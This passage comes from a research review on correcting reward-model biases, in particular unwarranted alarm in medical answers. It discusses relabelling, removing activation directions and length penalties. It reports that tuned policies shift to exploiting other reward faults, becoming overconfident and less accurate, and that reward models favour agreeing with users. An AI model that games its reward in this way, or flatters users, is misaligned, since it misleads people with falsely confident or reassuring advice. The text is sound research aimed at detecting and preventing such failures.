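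Changing the training data can therefore address both problems. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on 1,000 pairs and showed that a small amount of relabelling can greatly change a reward model's scores. To correct unwarranted alarm, experts would have to choose which labels to change, because reversing every choice that favoured an alarming answer would also reverse the correct choices.

Rewriting has the same difficulty. Like *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, *RewardExplainer* corrects a bias by adding the unwanted feature to rejected answers. In *RewardExplainer*, this improved all three corrected models' results on two tests of reward-model bias. For alarm, a developer should add the feature only on prompts where alarm is unwarranted. Where alarm is warranted, the rejected answer should be the version that plays down the danger.

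*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models to respond to features that affect quality and to ignore superficial ones. It uses a language model to make one relevant feature of an answer worse while changing little else. Alarm is not always relevant or always superficial, since it improves some answers and worsens others. A developer would have to define the relevant feature as how well an answer's alarm matches the danger.

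Clearer guidelines for annotators might cost less. They could have annotators judge how serious the danger is before choosing the better answer, and state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues tested the second idea on language models. ChatGPT Health had caught only about 48% of emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The service reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, so they gave that model the same cases and told it that a miss was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, without more unnecessary referrals.

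The model's probability estimates separated emergencies from other cases well, so most of the low detection rate seems to reflect a preference against sending people to hospital. However, the service caught fewer emergencies than those estimates would predict at the same false-alarm rate, and Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce its exact configuration.

Other studies also found that instructions mainly affect response bias. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found this by applying the same formulas to refusals of safe and unsafe requests. In *Represented but misread* (2026), attempts to shift models' response bias reliably did so in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, and changed sensitivity in three. These results are most relevant when the annotators are language models. Human annotators may respond differently, and no guideline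 will help people who can't tell which symptoms are dangerous.

### Adjusting scores after training

Developers can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues tried this on five reward models, four recent and one older. They took the model's final internal state, a long list of numbers h, for answers with an unwanted feature and for similar answers without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction before the model calculated its score:

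h_new = h − α · (p · h) · p

Most of the experiments used α = 1, which removes the direction completely. The method needs little labelled data and does not change the policy's training procedure.

The correction worked well on expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers had lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the correction, the average effect was close to zero. The method also reduced length biases. Removing the directions for length, position and uncertainty together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

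Correcting the bias against uncertainty also revealed that one of the models based on Qwen preferred confident answers more often when it could answer the question itself. Before the correction, it preferred the confident version of a correct answer almost every time on a test of general knowledge, whether or not it could identify the correct answer. Afterwards, it preferred the confident version 70% of the time on questions it could answer and 50% of the time on questions it couldn't.

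The correction had a different effect on agreement with the user. Before it, the same reward model accepted a user's wrong suggestion in 36.5% of the cases where it could have found the right answer, and a user's correct suggestion in 57.0% of the cases where it couldn't. The correction reduced these rates to 16.0% and 16.8%, so the model accepted far fewer wrong suggestions but also lost most of its tendency to accept correct ones. For another reward model, tested on mathematics questions, the correction raised acceptance of wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7% and lowered acceptance of correct ones from 96.3% to 27.6%.

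Alarm is more like agreement than length because its value depends on facts outside the wording. If a reward model represents "alarming" and "appropriately alarming" in nearly the same direction, removing the first would also remove the second. But the result for uncertainty shows that a correction can also reveal good judgment. Nobody has tested which would happen with alarm. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* finds individual neurons whose activity tracks a bias and holds them at a fixed value during scoring. If those neurons also carried information about real danger, fixing their values would remove that information too.

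The sentiment-aware penalty that Krasitskii and colleagues tried acts during tuning and does not change the reward model. It also loosens the restraint on emotional words whether or not they suit the facts.

### When a correction creates another fault

Even if a correction gives the right scores on a fixed set of answers, tuning may find a different fault to exploit. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this with a penalty on length. They tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a strong reward model, using a method that generates four answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. The reward was

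reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They used three values of λ and ran the training four times with each.

| λ | Average length in tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy | Accuracy on open questions | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But with the strongest penalty, the model answered fewer open questions correctly and was more confident, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Tuning without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty must have contributed to them.

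Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to earn a high score moved from length to confidence. The experiment only partly supports this. Confidence rose by 4 percentage points and accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in overconfidence came from additional mistakes. They did not directly test whether the reward model gave higher scores for confidence during tuning. The interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty is also wide, from 29% to 52%, and the experiment used one small policy and one reward model. Still, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the correction a success.

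They also proved that no measurement on a fixed set of answers can rule out such failures, even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer. In their example, features of answers follow bell curves, and the reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of the unwanted feature. Removing that reward changes the average quality of the tuned policy's answers by

−ρ/β

where ρ is the correlation between the feature and quality in the reference model's answers. With β = 1, quality falls by half a standard deviation if ρ is +0.5 and rises by the same amount if ρ is −0.5. The reward model, the correction and the results on the fixed test are identical in both cases.

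The same correction for alarm could therefore help one policy and harm another. Penalising alarm should improve a policy whose alarming answers are mostly exaggerations, but it would remove useful warnings from a policy whose alarming answers mostly mention real dangers.

Averages over many prompts can also hide a failure. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction for length on five reward models. Across all the answers to one set of prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But tuning compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. A correction for alarm could similarly appear to work perfectly on average if it penalised warranted alarm and still rewarded unwarranted alarm.

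A survey of 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another problem.

### The risk of false reassurance

The last row of the signal-detection table shows how a penalty on alarm could do harm even if it introduces no new fault. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.8 standard deviations of the score gap from the score of every alarmed answer. The reward model's preference for alarm falls from 40% to 15% on prompts where alarm is unwarranted, but it also falls from 80% to 52% where alarm is warranted. The penalty reduces the lean toward alarm but leaves the sensitivity at 1.1.

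Tuning could make this worse, because a policy that is no longer rewarded for urgency might be rewarded for confidence instead, which the reward models of Fein and colleagues favoured before correction. For example, "This is almost certainly a pulled muscle" is calm and confident, but it could be fatal advice for someone having a heart attack. It could also please a user who hopes that nothing is wrong.

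Nobody has published an experiment with a penalty on alarm, but Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested a related change in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the answers in 1,617 conversations to be warmer while keeping the content the same, then fine-tuned five language models on them. Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points across four tests and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. When users expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points.

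The experiment shows that training a model to change its tone can affect its accuracy, even when the training examples keep their content. It used supervised fine-tuning without a reward model, so it doesn't show what tuning against a penalty would do. The researchers also trained two of the models on a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. For a developer who wants to reduce alarm, plain wording may therefore be safer than comforting wording.

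A developer should test the correction on the policy's own answers after tuning. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying at least two different reference models and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as the targeted bias. To test a correction for alarm, the developer should tune one copy of the policy with it and another without it, then give both the same warranted and unwarranted prompts. Experts can check how often each copy names the danger, recommends the right action and describes the risk accurately. The correction has failed if the corrected copy tells fewer people with signs of a heart attack to call an ambulance, even if it gives better answers about headaches.
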